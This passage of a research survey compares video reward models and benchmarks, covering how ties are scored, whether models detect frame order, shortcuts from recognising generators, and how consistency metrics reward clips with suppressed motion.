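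Tang and colleagues also gave the model explicit criteria, called a rubric. This nearly doubled the spread of its scores, but accuracy fell to 75.4%, so a wider spread is not evidence of better agreement with people. Their own reward model, RewardVerse, is trained both to write the rubric and to assign scores, using only 480 preference pairs.

The way a benchmark counts tied scores can change how reward models rank. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of nine reward models, VisionReward moves from seventh place to second when the pairs it scores as ties are left out instead of counted as errors.

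### The best results of 2026

Tang and colleagues published results on VideoGen-RewardBench in September 2026, covering only visual quality and text alignment. VideoReward still has the highest accuracy. The figures for VideoReward and VisionReward match those that Liu and colleagues reported in 2025.

| Model | Visual quality, without ties | Visual quality, with ties | Text alignment, without ties | Text alignment, with ties |
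|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 75.7% | 59.7% | 72.2% | 53.8% |
| RewardVerse | 66.0% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 47.1% |
| VideoScore2 | 63.0% | 37.4% | 49.7% | 30.1% |
| VisionReward | 59.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 46.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 39.4% | 41.2% | 56.4% | 30.3% |

Tang and colleagues treat VideoReward as an upper limit rather than a competitor, because the same team produced both its training data and the benchmark. Annotators also judged the same three qualities for both, so VideoReward had learned the benchmark's definition of "visual quality". RewardVerse performs best among the other models.

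The columns with ties need caution. About 47% of the visual quality pairs are ties, so a model could reach 47% accuracy by calling every pair a tie. VideoScore2 and UnifiedReward fall below that, which suggests that, unlike VideoReward, they weren't given the best possible margin for calling ties. UnifiedReward's accuracy without ties, 39.4%, is probably so low because it gave many pairs equal grades, not because it consistently preferred worse clips.

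A team other than VideoReward's collected the human grades for EvalVerse, a 2026 benchmark for film-like video, which removes VideoReward's advantage. Averaged over the ten qualities all the models cover, the Spearman correlation with the human grades is 0.43 for VideoScore2, 0.40 for VideoReward, 0.35 for VisionReward, 0.33 for UnifiedReward and 0.13 for VideoScore. RewardVerse reaches 0.45, but its few training pairs came from EvalVerse. On clips and qualities unlike those in its training data, VideoReward no longer leads, and none of the models agrees closely with people.

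The scoring rule strongly affects results on MJ-Bench-Video. VideoScore2 has an accuracy of 67.1% in Kim and colleagues' comparison, while no model exceeds 33.1% for overall preference in the FIRM-Video study. Zhang and colleagues treat two clips as tied if their average scores differ by no more than half a point, and give only half credit for a correctly predicted tie. The two sets of results can't be combined into one ranking.

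GenAI-Bench has also become less useful, because its two-second clips come from old generators. A reward model's success on them is weak evidence of how well it will judge clips from current generators. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* still used the benchmark in 2026.

### Video with sound

Many generators now produce sound together with the picture, so a clip can look right but sound wrong. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing metrics on 1,150 pairs of such clips. Each metric measures part of the experience, such as picture quality, audio quality or the timing between picture and sound. A metric that gave both clips the same score got half credit. Overall accuracy ranged from 50.35% to 57.04%, and combining all seven metrics reached only 58.70%.

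The test has three parts. In 400 easy pairs, one clip is clearly better. In 250 hard pairs, the same generator made both clips from the same prompt with different random seeds. The remaining 500 pairs come from commercial generators that were not used for training, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

| Score | Easy pairs | Same generator | New generators | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 62.25% | 53.20% | 48.40% | 54.26% |
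| Seven metrics combined | 67.00% | 58.00% | 52.40% | 58.70% |
| VA-Judger | 76.25% | 66.00% | 63.40% | 68.43% |

The pairs from one generator resemble the choice a user faces after making several clips from one prompt. On these 250 pairs, VideoReward (listed in the study under its project name, VideoAlign) matched the raters' choice 53.20% of the time, which is within the range expected from guessing. But VideoReward doesn't process sound, and raters may have chosen some clips for their sound, so this isn't a fair test of how well it rates the picture alone.

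VA-Judger processes the prompt, picture and sound together, and writes grades for five qualities before choosing a clip. It was trained on reasoning written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. For hard pairs, Huang and colleagues kept Gemini's response only if Gemini chose the same clip as the human annotator and graded that clip higher on every quality the annotator had given as a reason. They kept 4,436 responses. In a final stage, VA-Judger was rewarded for choosing the right clip and for ranking the two clips correctly on those qualities.

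Asking for written reasoning helped much less than this training. Qwen3-Omni, the general model VA-Judger started from, scored 56.61% without reasoning and 57.83% with it, about 10 points below VA-Judger.

### Worlds with camera controls

A camera-controlled world model makes a video from a starting image and a series of commands, such as "move forward" or "turn left". The video has to look good and follow the commands. In *WorldReward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 760 pairs of these videos. Three annotators compared each pair on camera control, appearance and motion, and could call a tie on any of the three. A score had to predict which video won or whether they tied, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

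| Model | Type | Camera control | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldReward | Reward model for this task | 77.63% | 81.32% | 73.03% |
| GPT-5.5 | Vision-language judge | 74.21% | 79.87% | 69.47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Vision-language judge | 65.79% | 80.13% | 60.79% |
| HPSv3 | Reward model for images | – | 73.68% | – |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | General reward model | – | 64.34% | 49.32% |
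| VideoReward | General reward model | – | 61.32% | 40.13% |

Without a tie margin, VideoReward gets nearly every tied pair wrong, which may explain part of its low result on motion. But HPSv3 also gives continuous scores, and it did 12 points better on appearance even though it scores only single frames. VideoReward again seems to lose accuracy on videos unlike its training data. The videos here last about 12 seconds, at least twice as long as its training clips, and show continuous camera movement through a scene.

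WorldReward compares two videos in chunks of four commands, because a wrong turn that lasts half a second is easier to find in a short chunk than among 184 frames. For each chunk, the model receives the starting image, an overview of frames from both videos, and a close comparison of the frames before and after each command. It picks a winner for every chunk, and these picks count as votes on which video is better overall.

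WorldReward's training data began as reasoning generated by Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 then inspected the images and revised 42.1% of the examples, usually changing only the wording. Human reviewers accepted 87% of the revisions they checked. WorldReward was more accurate than both models that produced its training data. Its lead over Gemini on appearance is only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance with 760 pairs, but its leads on motion and camera control are larger.

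### Vision-language judges and trained reward models

In 2024, trained reward models were clearly better than general judges at matching human preferences. On GenAI-Bench without ties, Xu and colleagues measured agreement of 54.3% for GPT-4o and 61.7% for Gemini, compared with 71.4% for VideoScore and 74.4% for VisionReward. They also left out pairs that the judges themselves called ties, which favoured the judges.

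By 2026, how the models ranked depended on the task. On camera-controlled video, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far more accurate than the general reward models. WorldReward, which was trained for that task, was 1 to 4 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on each quality and about 12 points ahead of Gemini on camera control and motion. On video with sound, Gemini agreed with annotators on 80% of 200 easy pairs and 60% of 200 hard ones. VA-Judger agreed with them on 76% of easy pairs and 66% of hard ones, but it was tested on different pairs, and the samples are too small to establish a difference on either kind.

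The FIRM-Video study makes a more detailed comparison, using 250 clips that experts graded from 1 to 5. The table gives the average error in points and then the Spearman correlation with the experts' grades.

| Model | Match with prompt | Physical plausibility | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 1.66 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.27 / 0.54 | 1.44 / 0.41 |
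| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.93 / 0.60 | 1.79 / 0.29 | 1.28 / 0.34 |
| FIRM-Video-8B, trained from it | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.51 |

GPT-5 is the best judge of whether a clip matches its prompt. On physical plausibility, FIRM-Video-8B's average error is about half of GPT-5's and a third smaller than Gemini's. But its correlation with the experts is almost the same as Gemini's, so the two rank clips about equally well. The smaller error matters to a developer who discards every clip graded below 3, but Gemini may be just as good for a user who only wants the most plausible of several clips.

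## Whether a reward model sees the quality it scores

A reward model can pick the same clips as people for the wrong reason. Suppose raters compare the motion in two clips, one from a strong generator and one from a weak one. The strong generator's clip has better motion, but it is also sharper and matches the prompt more closely. A model that responds only to sharpness picks the right clip and seems to measure motion well. But it can't identify the clip with better motion when both are equally sharp, as they often are when a user chooses among several clips from one generator.

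In October 2026, researchers at the University of Washington and Meta published *IsoVRBench*, a benchmark that tests for this problem using 8,000 pairs of clips that differ in a known way.

### Eight deliberate changes

Each pair starts with a five-second clip from Wan 2.2 A14B. A controlled intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one property, then produces a worse version. The original is the better clip by construction, so nobody has to label the pair. The researchers made 1,000 pairs with each of eight changes:

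- Shuffled segments: they cut the clip into six segments and reordered them so that none stayed in place.
- Held frames: they kept 8 to 12 frames and repeated each one until the next, so that the motion stutters.
- Regenerated motion: they kept 8 or 12 frames and had the same generator fill the gaps between them again.
- Changed attribute: they edited or removed one detail of the prompt and generated a new clip from the same seed. Models then score this clip against the original prompt.
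- Fewer steps: they used the same prompt and seed but removed the noise in 8 steps instead of 50.
- Weaker generator: three of the changes replace the generator with a smaller one. Wan 2.2 5B continues from the original's first frame in one set and works from the prompt alone in another, and Wan 2.1 1.3B makes the third set.

Pairs made by shuffling or holding frames, or by regenerating the motion, test a model's motion score. Changing an attribute tests its score for prompt match, and generating with fewer steps tests its score for visual quality. Using a weaker generator affects all three at once, so those pairs test overall scores and resemble the pairs in ordinary benchmarks.

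Raters compared 45 pairs of clips for each change to check that people notice it. They judged visual quality, motion and prompt match separately, and could call ties. They agreed with the intended answer on 347 of 360 pairs, or 96.4%. They also called a tie on all 64 control pairs, which showed the same clip twice.

The raters were right about all 45 shuffled pairs, though a sample of 45 can't rule out a true accuracy as low as about 93%. The researchers chose the 1,000 clips with the most motion for shuffling, because reordering a nearly still clip makes no visible difference. The choice of clips affects how well people do on such tests. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), ten people watched everyday clips forwards and backwards and misjudged 39% of the reversed ones.

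The ratings also showed that it is hard to judge one quality at a time. When the motion had been regenerated, raters preferred the original's visual quality in 17 of the 20 pairs where they chose a winner, but in none of the 17 corresponding pairs of single frames. The poor motion apparently lowered their opinion of the picture. Labels for "visual quality" in ordinary preference data probably also partly reflect motion.

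### Accuracy on each change

The researchers tested nine reward models and two vision-language judges. If a model had a separate score for the quality in question, they used that score. In the table, a tie counts as an error, and guessing would score 50%.

| Change | People | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models | Median of nine | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled segments | 100% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 47.7% | 58.9% |
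| Held frames | 93% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 39.8% | 64.7% |
| Regenerated motion | 100% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 56.8% | 57.5% |
| Changed attribute | 98% | 74.1% | 78.9% | 66.2% | 71.4% |
| Fewer steps | 84% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 76.8% | 77.1% |
| Wan 2.2 5B, same first frame | 98% | 73.6% | 76.3% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| Wan 2.2 5B | 98% | 77.9% | 89.6% | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 100% | 64.9% | 81.6% | 72.9% | 76.0% |
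| Average | 96.4% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 66.2% | 70.1% |

VideoReward has the highest average and is the best reward model on all three changes to motion, but it ranks seventh of nine at telling Wan 2.2 A14B from the smallest generator. By contrast, PickScore, the reward model for still images, has the best result on the Wan 2.2 5B pairs, at 89.6%, but reaches only 45.0% on shuffled segments. Single frames are evidently enough to tell a stronger generator from a weaker one.

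Differences between rows depend partly on how strong each change was. With 16 steps instead of 8, the worse clip is less obviously worse, and eight of the nine models were 7.4 to 14.2 points less accurate. The table therefore can't show that models generally judge prompt match better than motion. The gap between models and people on the same change is more informative, and it is largest for shuffled segments.

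The other judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 69.3% and got 57.1% on shuffled segments. Both judges processed only eight frames per clip, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these results may not hold for the strongest judges of late 2026.

*SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in long videos made by people. The study moved five consecutive scenes of each video to random positions. People identified the original 86.6% of the time, GPT-5 50.3% and VideoScore 46.3%. GPT-5 received one frame per scene and a prompt that described the scenes in order, so in principle it had enough information to notice the move. When the study instead replaced the backgrounds in some scenes, GPT-5 was right 98.9% of the time and people 95.0%.

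### Ties between a clip and its shuffled copy

*IsoVRBench* counts ties as errors, which accounts for some of its lowest figures. The table shows accuracy on shuffled segments with and without this rule. LiFT, a 2024 reward model, gives very coarse scores.

| Reward model | Ties count as errors | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| VideoScore 1.1 | 54.2% | 57.9% |
| UnifiedReward 2.0 | 52.6% | 53.1% |
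| VideoScore | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 47.7% | 48.5% |
| PickScore | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| VideoScore2 | 38.2% | 54.0% |
| VisionReward | 27.7% | 47.4% |
| LiFT | 11.9% | 43.0% |

The two figures imply that VisionReward gave both clips the same score in about 42% of these pairs, so its 27.7% doesn't show that it prefers shuffled clips. Ties are unsurprising for a model that adds up answers to yes-or-no questions, because the scores are identical if shuffling changes none of the answers. LiFT tied on about 72%. With half credit for each tie, both models would score about 48%, close to guessing. A tie is still a failure, because the model missed a change that people noticed in every pair they checked.

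PickScore rates frames one at a time, so it can't detect their order. Yet its 45.0% accuracy is further below 50% than chance would normally produce in 1,000 pairs, probably because it samples six frames per clip and shuffling changes which frames it samples. The same effect could shift other models' accuracies by a few points, so an accuracy between about 45% and 55% is weak evidence of whether a model detects order. VideoReward's 61% is more convincing evidence that it detects something about order.

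### Why more frames help so little

VideoReward normally processes about ten frames from a five-second clip, so it might miss what happens between them. To test this, each model was given between 4 and 48 frames. Going from four frames to the most a model could process raised average accuracy by 4.4 points on held frames but only 1.5 points on shuffled segments.

Results varied widely around these averages. On held frames, VideoReward gained 24.6 points to reach 82.3%, and GPT-4.1 gained 18.9. On shuffled segments, VideoReward gained 16.9 points to reach 66.1%, the best result of any model, while GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1. VideoReward might have improved further with more frames, but it was tested only up to 32 because 48 didn't fit in the memory of one processor.

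Denser sampling makes held frames easier to detect because neighbouring frames in the sample are then often identical, which is rare with four frames taken more than a second apart. In a shuffled clip, however, ten frames already include one or two from each of the six segments, so adding more mostly repeats what those segments look like. To detect that the segments are out of order, a model has to relate frames that are far apart in time.

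Denser sampling can also help a model detect the sudden jumps in the picture at a shuffled clip's one to five cuts, which doesn't require understanding the events. People may have noticed the jumps too, so their perfect score shows that they could tell something was wrong, but not that they had worked out the correct order.

### Why preference labels may not teach frame order

*ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model learns to use frame order only if it needs that order to predict its training labels. Suppose a model is being trained to tell whether a car speeds up or slows down, but the cars that speed up always end nearer the edge of the picture. The model can then get every label right from the car's final position, without comparing frames in order.

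To state the condition exactly, let M(V) be the frames of clip V as an unordered collection. Order is necessary for telling label c from label c′ if, for every question q,

P(M(V) | q, c) = P(M(V) | q, c′).

If any given collection of frames is equally likely under both labels, a model that ignores frame order can do no better than always giving the more common label. One way to meet this condition is to pair each clip of a car speeding up with the same clip played backwards, which shows the car slowing down.

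Luan and colleagues trained three vision-language models on 4,000 synthetic clips, most of them designed to meet this condition exactly or approximately. Average accuracy on four motion benchmarks rose by 4.9 to 7.6 points. Training on the same clips with their frames shuffled changed accuracy by less than one point, so nearly all of the gain came from frame order.

Ordinary preference pairs don't meet the condition. The two clips usually come from different generators, and the frames alone often reveal which clip people preferred. A clip and its shuffled copy contain the same frames, so a model that ignores their order can't tell the two apart. *IsoVRBench* trained two models with VideoReward's design partly on such pairs, and they reached 84.9% and 89.5% accuracy on shuffled clips from new prompts. Both sample two frames per second, as VideoReward does. VideoReward's low accuracy on shuffled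 clips therefore comes mainly from its training data, not from its design or sampling rate.

Many of the general models that developers build reward models from also make little use of frame order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) compared accuracy on ordered and shuffled frames, and 38 of its 41 margins of error for the difference included zero. Newer models may be improving. In *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), two of three models scored about 9 or 10 points higher with the frames in order, excluding questions about an on-screen clock. The third, Gemma-4-12B, gained only about 2 points.

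### Predicting preferences from the generators' names

A model can also match human choices by recognising which generator made each clip. To test how far this could go, *IsoVRBench* builds a predictor that receives only the names of the two generators. The paper splits each benchmark into five parts. For a pair in one part, the predictor picks whichever of the two generators people preferred more often in the other four.

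The table compares it with reward models on video pairs in which people chose a winner. The VBench-2.0 figures cover 2,494 pairs from four of the benchmark's 18 dimensions.

| Benchmark | Generators | Names only | VideoReward | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% (UnifiedReward 2.0) |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% (UnifiedReward-Flex) |
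| VBench-2.0, four dimensions | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% (VideoScore and VideoScore 1.1) |

The predictor beats VideoReward on all three benchmarks. Generators differ so much in quality that their usual ranking matches about three quarters of the labels. On VideoGen-RewardBench, generators' win rates range from 16.8% for EasyAnimate v4 to 80.9% for Kling 1.5. An accuracy of 73% on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can tell a generator's good clips from its bad ones. Inbasekar and colleagues' results had the same problem, because always choosing the higher-rated generator would have matched the votes about as well as their judge's scores did.

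But the test doesn't show that VideoReward works by recognising generators. The predictor learns the rankings from human labels in the same benchmark, which VideoReward has no access to. A reward model that measures quality will also score better generators higher most of the time, because their clips are usually better. And if VideoReward could recognise every generator and had learned how people ranked them, it would score about as well as the predictor, but it scores 4 to 28 points lower.

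A reward model that clearly beats the predictor must be using information about individual clips. UnifiedReward 2.0 and UnifiedReward-Flex both beat it by more than 6 points on GenAI-Bench. Their accuracy on shuffled segments is close to 50%, so that information is unlikely to be frame order.

However, reward models can come to depend on features specific to one generator. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained only on clips from Wan 2.1. It transferred poorly to nearly finished clips from other generators, and the researchers attribute this to textures and flaws typical of Wan 2.1. *SoliReward* (2025) recommends testing reward models on generators they weren't trained on, because accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to usefulness. Such tests show whether a model depends on familiar textures, but the new generators still differ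 from one another in quality. Using pairs of clips from a single generator removes both clues. VideoReward did little better than guessing on such pairs in the VA-Judger study, although the clips had sound that it couldn't process.

A benchmark may fail to measure finer abilities if differences between generators dominate its labels. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in the same order as the Wan 2.2 5B pairs do. Across five published benchmarks, rank correlations with accuracy on shuffled segments ran from −0.15 to 0.37, and none was significant. With only nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant, so a moderate link remains possible. VideoGen-RewardBench does reflect one ability that depends on time, since its ranking has a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking on held frames.

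Two of those five benchmarks, TemporalBench and TempCompass, were designed to test understanding of time. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that models can answer many questions that require several frames even when the video is shuffled or reversed, which may explain the two benchmarks' weak correlations.

### Does VideoReward favour familiar generators?

*IsoVRBench* also claims that VideoReward favours generators from its training data. As evidence, it reports the share of comparisons that each of VBench-2.0's four generators wins when judged by people and when judged by VideoReward.

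| Generator | In training data, according to *IsoVRBench* | In Liu and colleagues' list | People | VideoReward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes | Yes, in earlier versions | 64.6% | 70.9% | +6.3 |
| Sora | No | No | 61.9% | 47.9% | −14.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | No | No | 47.6% | 41.1% | −6.5 |
| CogVideo | Yes | No | 28.1% | 40.9% | +12.8 |

The claim depends on CogVideo, the generator that VideoReward overrates most, but the 12 training generators that Liu and colleagues list include no version of it. *IsoVRBench* seems to have mistaken VideoGen-RewardBench for the training data. VideoGen-RewardBench is a separate test set, which Liu and colleagues built from clips released with Zeng, Yang and colleagues' *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024). It also includes clips from generators that VideoReward never trained on, such as MiniMax, which made one of the clips in the documentation's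 example pair.

With the list corrected, VideoReward overrates Kling, the one familiar generator, and one of the three unfamiliar ones. Kling is only partly familiar, because VideoReward was trained on versions 1.0 and 1.5 and Zheng and colleagues tested version 1.6. *IsoVRBench* calculates that its original pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

Frequent random scoring errors would explain part of the pattern more simply, because they pull every win rate towards 50%, raising CogVideo's and lowering Sora's. They wouldn't explain why VideoReward overrates Kling or underrates HunyuanVideo. VideoReward may still favour generators whose videos it was trained on, but a comparison of four generators, only one of which was in its training data, can't establish that.

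### Do edited clips resemble real errors?

A reward model could fail a test that shuffles six pieces of a clip and still judge generators' actual errors well, because no generator makes that error. The same objection applies to other tests built from edited videos, such as the pairs in *CodingVBench* (2026).

Generators do make mistakes with order, though. Wan 2.2 5B scores only 19.9% on the VBench-2.0 dimension for the order of motions. If a prompt asks for a woman who pours tea and then sits down, a reward model that ignores order can't distinguish a correct clip from one in which she sits down first. Shuffling is artificial, but it tests an ability that prompts like this require.

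Training a reward model on edited pairs tests more directly whether the edits resemble real errors. If they had nothing in common, the model would do badly on ordinary clips that people had compared. *IsoVRBench* trained two models on 160,000 edited pairs, 20,000 for each change, with prompts that don't appear in the benchmark. IsoVRM-Q2 starts from the same general model as VideoReward and uses no human preference labels. IsoVRM-VR starts from VideoReward, so its training combines human labels with edited pairs. The table gives their accuracy on human-labelled pairs, excluding ties.

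| Benchmark | Pairs | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

VideoReward's 56.3% on VBench-2.0 covers 11,029 pairs. It is not comparable with the 50.6% in the test of generator names, which covers 2,494.

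Without any human preference labels, IsoVRM-Q2 comes within 2 points of VideoReward on the first two benchmarks and beats it on VBench-2.0. Comparisons with weaker generators explain little of this, since leaving them out of the training data lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points on VideoGen-RewardBench and 1.6 on GenAI-Bench. The differences created by editing clips therefore have a good deal in common with those that people notice in ordinary clips. But the reported results don't separate the effects of each change, so shuffled clips may have contributed little.

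IsoVRM-VR's results suggest that frame order rarely determines the labels in VideoGen-RewardBench. The extra training raised the model's accuracy on shuffled segments from 60.8% to 89.5%, but raised that on VideoGen-RewardBench by only 0.1 points. On MJ-Bench-Video, it judges only three more pairs correctly than VideoReward.

The large gain on VBench-2.0 may come from favoring the better generators rather than from judging individual clips better. VideoReward and IsoVRM-VR both rank the four generators in the same order as people do, but VideoReward barely separates HunyuanVideo from CogVideo, while IsoVRM-VR exaggerates all the gaps. By IsoVRM-VR's scores, Kling wins 81.2% of comparisons and CogVideo 9.7%, compared with 64.6% and 28.1% according to people. IsoVRM-VR's win rates differ from the human ones by 12 points on average, and VideoReward's by 10. A model that exaggerates the gaps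 can still gain accuracy, because always choosing the better generator matches most labels.

Training on edited pairs may also teach a reward model to detect traces of the editing that viewers don't notice or don't mind. On new prompts, both IsoVRM models identify the original at least 99% of the time for six of the eight changes. One of the six is fewer steps, where people agreed with the intended answer only 84% of the time. *GT-SVJ* describes another reward model trained on constructed clips, which uses subtle changes to the compressed version of the video, including shuffled frames, to try to avoid such shortcuts.

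### Generators trained with the new reward models

*IsoVRBench* then trained three copies of Wan 2.2 5B, each with a different reward model. The generator made eight clips for every prompt, and training made it more likely to produce clips like those that scored well among the eight. After 300 training steps, raters compared the three generators' clips for 80 new prompts, going through all 240 comparisons three times.

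| Reward model used in training | Comparisons won | VBench-2.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 43.3% | 49.0 |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 55.4% | 49.8 |
| IsoVRM-VR | 51.2% | 51.5 |

People preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 generator to the VideoReward generator in 56.2% of direct comparisons, and the IsoVRM-VR generator to the VideoReward generator in 57.1%. Two passes over the same pair of clips agreed only 59.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.18. The three passes also used the same clips, so they aren't independent samples. A rough calculation that allows for this gives margins of error of 7 to 8 points, so neither lead clearly rules out a tie.

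Within a single pass, the choices among the three clips for a prompt were almost always consistent, but the rankings often differed between passes. The choices formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) in only 5 of 240 cases, while random choices would do so in a quarter of cases, so the disagreement doesn't look like carelessness. Raters never compared these generators with the untrained Wan 2.2 5B, so the study can't show whether people prefer any of the three to it.

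The untrained generator scores 47.3 on VBench-2.0, lower than any of the trained ones, but the differences between the trained generators depend heavily on one dimension. On multi-view consistency, which measures whether a scene stays the same from different viewpoints, the VideoReward generator scores 33.4 and the other two about 70. Without that dimension, the IsoVRM-Q2 generator goes from 0.8 points ahead of the VideoReward generator to about 1.3 points behind. The IsoVRM-VR generator's lead over the VideoReward generator shrinks from 2.5 points to about 0.6, and it disappears if diversity, the dimension with the smallest sample, is also left out. The published scores don't support the researchers' claim that removing multi-view consistency alone reverses the IsoVRM-VR generator's lead.

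There is also no sign that training with a reward model more sensitive to frame order makes a generator better at ordering motions. On VBench-2.0's dimension for the order of motions, the generator scored 19.9 before training, 17.1 after training with VideoReward, 17.7 with IsoVRM-Q2 and 13.8 with IsoVRM-VR, the most order-sensitive of the three reward models. Each score is based on 181 clips, so the drops could be due to chance.

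## Motion and consistency: why a still clip can score well

Any score that rewards similarity between neighbouring frames, such as VBench's consistency and flicker scores, is highest for a clip in which nothing moves. A generator or editing tool can therefore raise such a score by removing movement from a clip while keeping its length (motion suppression).

### How repeated frames raise a score

Even partly suppressing motion raises the consistency score. Suppose neighbouring frames in a clip have an average similarity of 0.87, and a copy of the same length keeps only every second frame and shows each one twice. About half of the neighbouring pairs in the copy are identical, so their similarity is 1. The other pairs are frames that were two apart in the original. If their average similarity is 0.84, the copy averages 0.92.

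The copy tends to score higher than the original because differences between frames tend to level off. Once a walker has moved clear of the spot where she stood, a further step adds little to the difference. The copy would score no better only if frames two apart differed twice as much as neighbours, with a similarity of 0.74. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements close to the numbers in this example. With features from the image network DINO, its clips averaged 0.869 in the original, 0.919 with every second frame shown twice, 0.950 with every fourth frame shown four times, and 1 when frozen.

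Adding a reward for movement may not fix the bias toward still clips, because optical flow measures how far pixels travel, not whether anything happens. If a person who fills a tenth of the picture walks 10 pixels per frame against a still background, the average displacement is 1 pixel. A camera drifting across an empty room at 2 pixels per frame doubles that average, while neighbouring frames stay almost identical. A generator trained to increase both frame similarity and movement can therefore score well on both by adding slow camera drift to scenes in which nothing happens. Shaking the picture also adds displacement. VBench's dynamic degree has the same weakness, even though it uses only the largest 5% of displacements, because a drifting camera moves every pixel.

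### Edited videos and their suppressed copies

Li and colleagues studied editing models, which change an existing video as the user instructs. If the instruction is to change a walking man's coat, he should keep walking. They took 120 edits made by eight models from 2023 and 2024. The edits came from VE-Bench, a dataset with human ratings. They made three copies of each edit with suppressed motion: one showing every second frame twice, one showing every fourth frame four times, and one holding the first frame throughout.

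They then scored all four versions. One score combined common metrics for following the instruction, preserving the source video and staying consistent over time. The table compares it with scores from two learned reward models and with random scores.

| Score | Original beats copy with doubled frames | Original beats frozen copy | A suppressed copy scores highest | Correlation with human ratings of originals |
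|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 6% | 1% | 97% | 0.55 |
| VideoScore 1.1 | 58% | 50% | 80% | 0.18 |
| VideoReward, overall | 35% | 43% | 76% | 0.46 |
| VideoReward, motion | 11% | 7% | 98% | 0.09 |
| Random scores | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0 |

With three copies against one original, random scores would put a copy first 75% of the time. VideoScore and VideoReward's overall score are close to that rate, so they fail to detect suppression more than they reward it. The composite and VideoReward's motion score put a copy first 97% and 98% of the time, so they clearly favour suppressed copies.

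The consistency term causes much of the composite's bias. Without it, the composite ranked a suppressed copy first in 62% of cases, less often than random scores would. On a second set of edits, made with the model UniVideo, removing the term lowered the figure from 100% to 83%, so the other terms don't always keep the composite from favoring suppressed copies.

VideoReward's three quality scores rank the clips differently. Its text alignment score ranked a copy with suppressed motion above the original in only 22% of cases, which partly offsets the motion score in the overall result. The motion score also depends on how the movement is lost. When Li and colleagues inserted four short freezes at random points, it ranked the original higher in 69% of cases. When they slowed the action fivefold by blending neighbouring frames, it did so in only 11%, so it apparently penalises abrupt stops but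 not an even loss of movement.

Claude Opus 4.8, used as a vision-language judge, penalized frozen clips but not clips with milder motion suppression. On a scale of 1 to 7, it gave UniVideo's original edits an average of 5.29, copies with doubled frames 5.38, copies with quadrupled frames 5.29 and frozen copies 3.71. It gave the frozen copy the lowest score for every source video.

People noticed even when the frames were only doubled. Li and colleagues asked 25 raters which clip in a pair better carried out the instruction, collecting 500 votes on 100 pairs. The raters preferred the original to the copy with doubled frames in 96% of votes and to the copy with quadrupled frames in 98%. They always preferred it to a fake in which the first frame moved according to the optical flow of an unrelated video. Across the 90 pairs in these three comparisons, the composite agreed with the majority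 of raters 32% of the time and VideoReward's motion score 23%.

The raters never compared an original with a fully frozen copy. Repeating frames also makes movement stutter without slowing it, since the walker still covers the same distance in the same time. The votes therefore show that people dislike stutter, but not that they want more movement.

### How a biased score can still agree with ratings

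The composite's correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, which is respectable for a clip-level score, was measured across unaltered edits of different videos. The 97% failure rate comes from comparing each edit with altered copies of itself, so the two figures don't conflict.

Suppose people rate three edits 2, 4 and 6, and the composite gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Now suppose freezing a clip adds 0.1 to its composite score. Each frozen copy then scores higher than its original, but the correlation is still 1 because it is calculated only from the originals.

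The amount of movement in the real edits barely correlated with the human ratings (−0.09), so a metric could rate movement wrongly and still agree with people almost as well. Validation on ordinary outputs can't reveal a fault that appears only in clips the editing models didn't make. Training on the score is likely to produce such clips if they score well.

### What happened when the scores guided training

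Li and colleagues first adjusted only the starting noise of single UniVideo clips to raise the composite score. Once a clip matched the appearance of a reference edit, they held the appearance terms at that level, so only the consistency term could improve further. Movement fell by 55%, while an automatic measure of how well the clip matched the instruction rose from 0.61 to 0.72. The experiment isolates the consistency term, so it shows what that term rewards but not what ordinary training would do.

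They then trained the editing models using each score's gradient, which shows how to change a model's weights to raise the score. The table shows the resulting change in movement, measured by optical flow.

| Score used in training | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore's temporal consistency | −21% | −42% |
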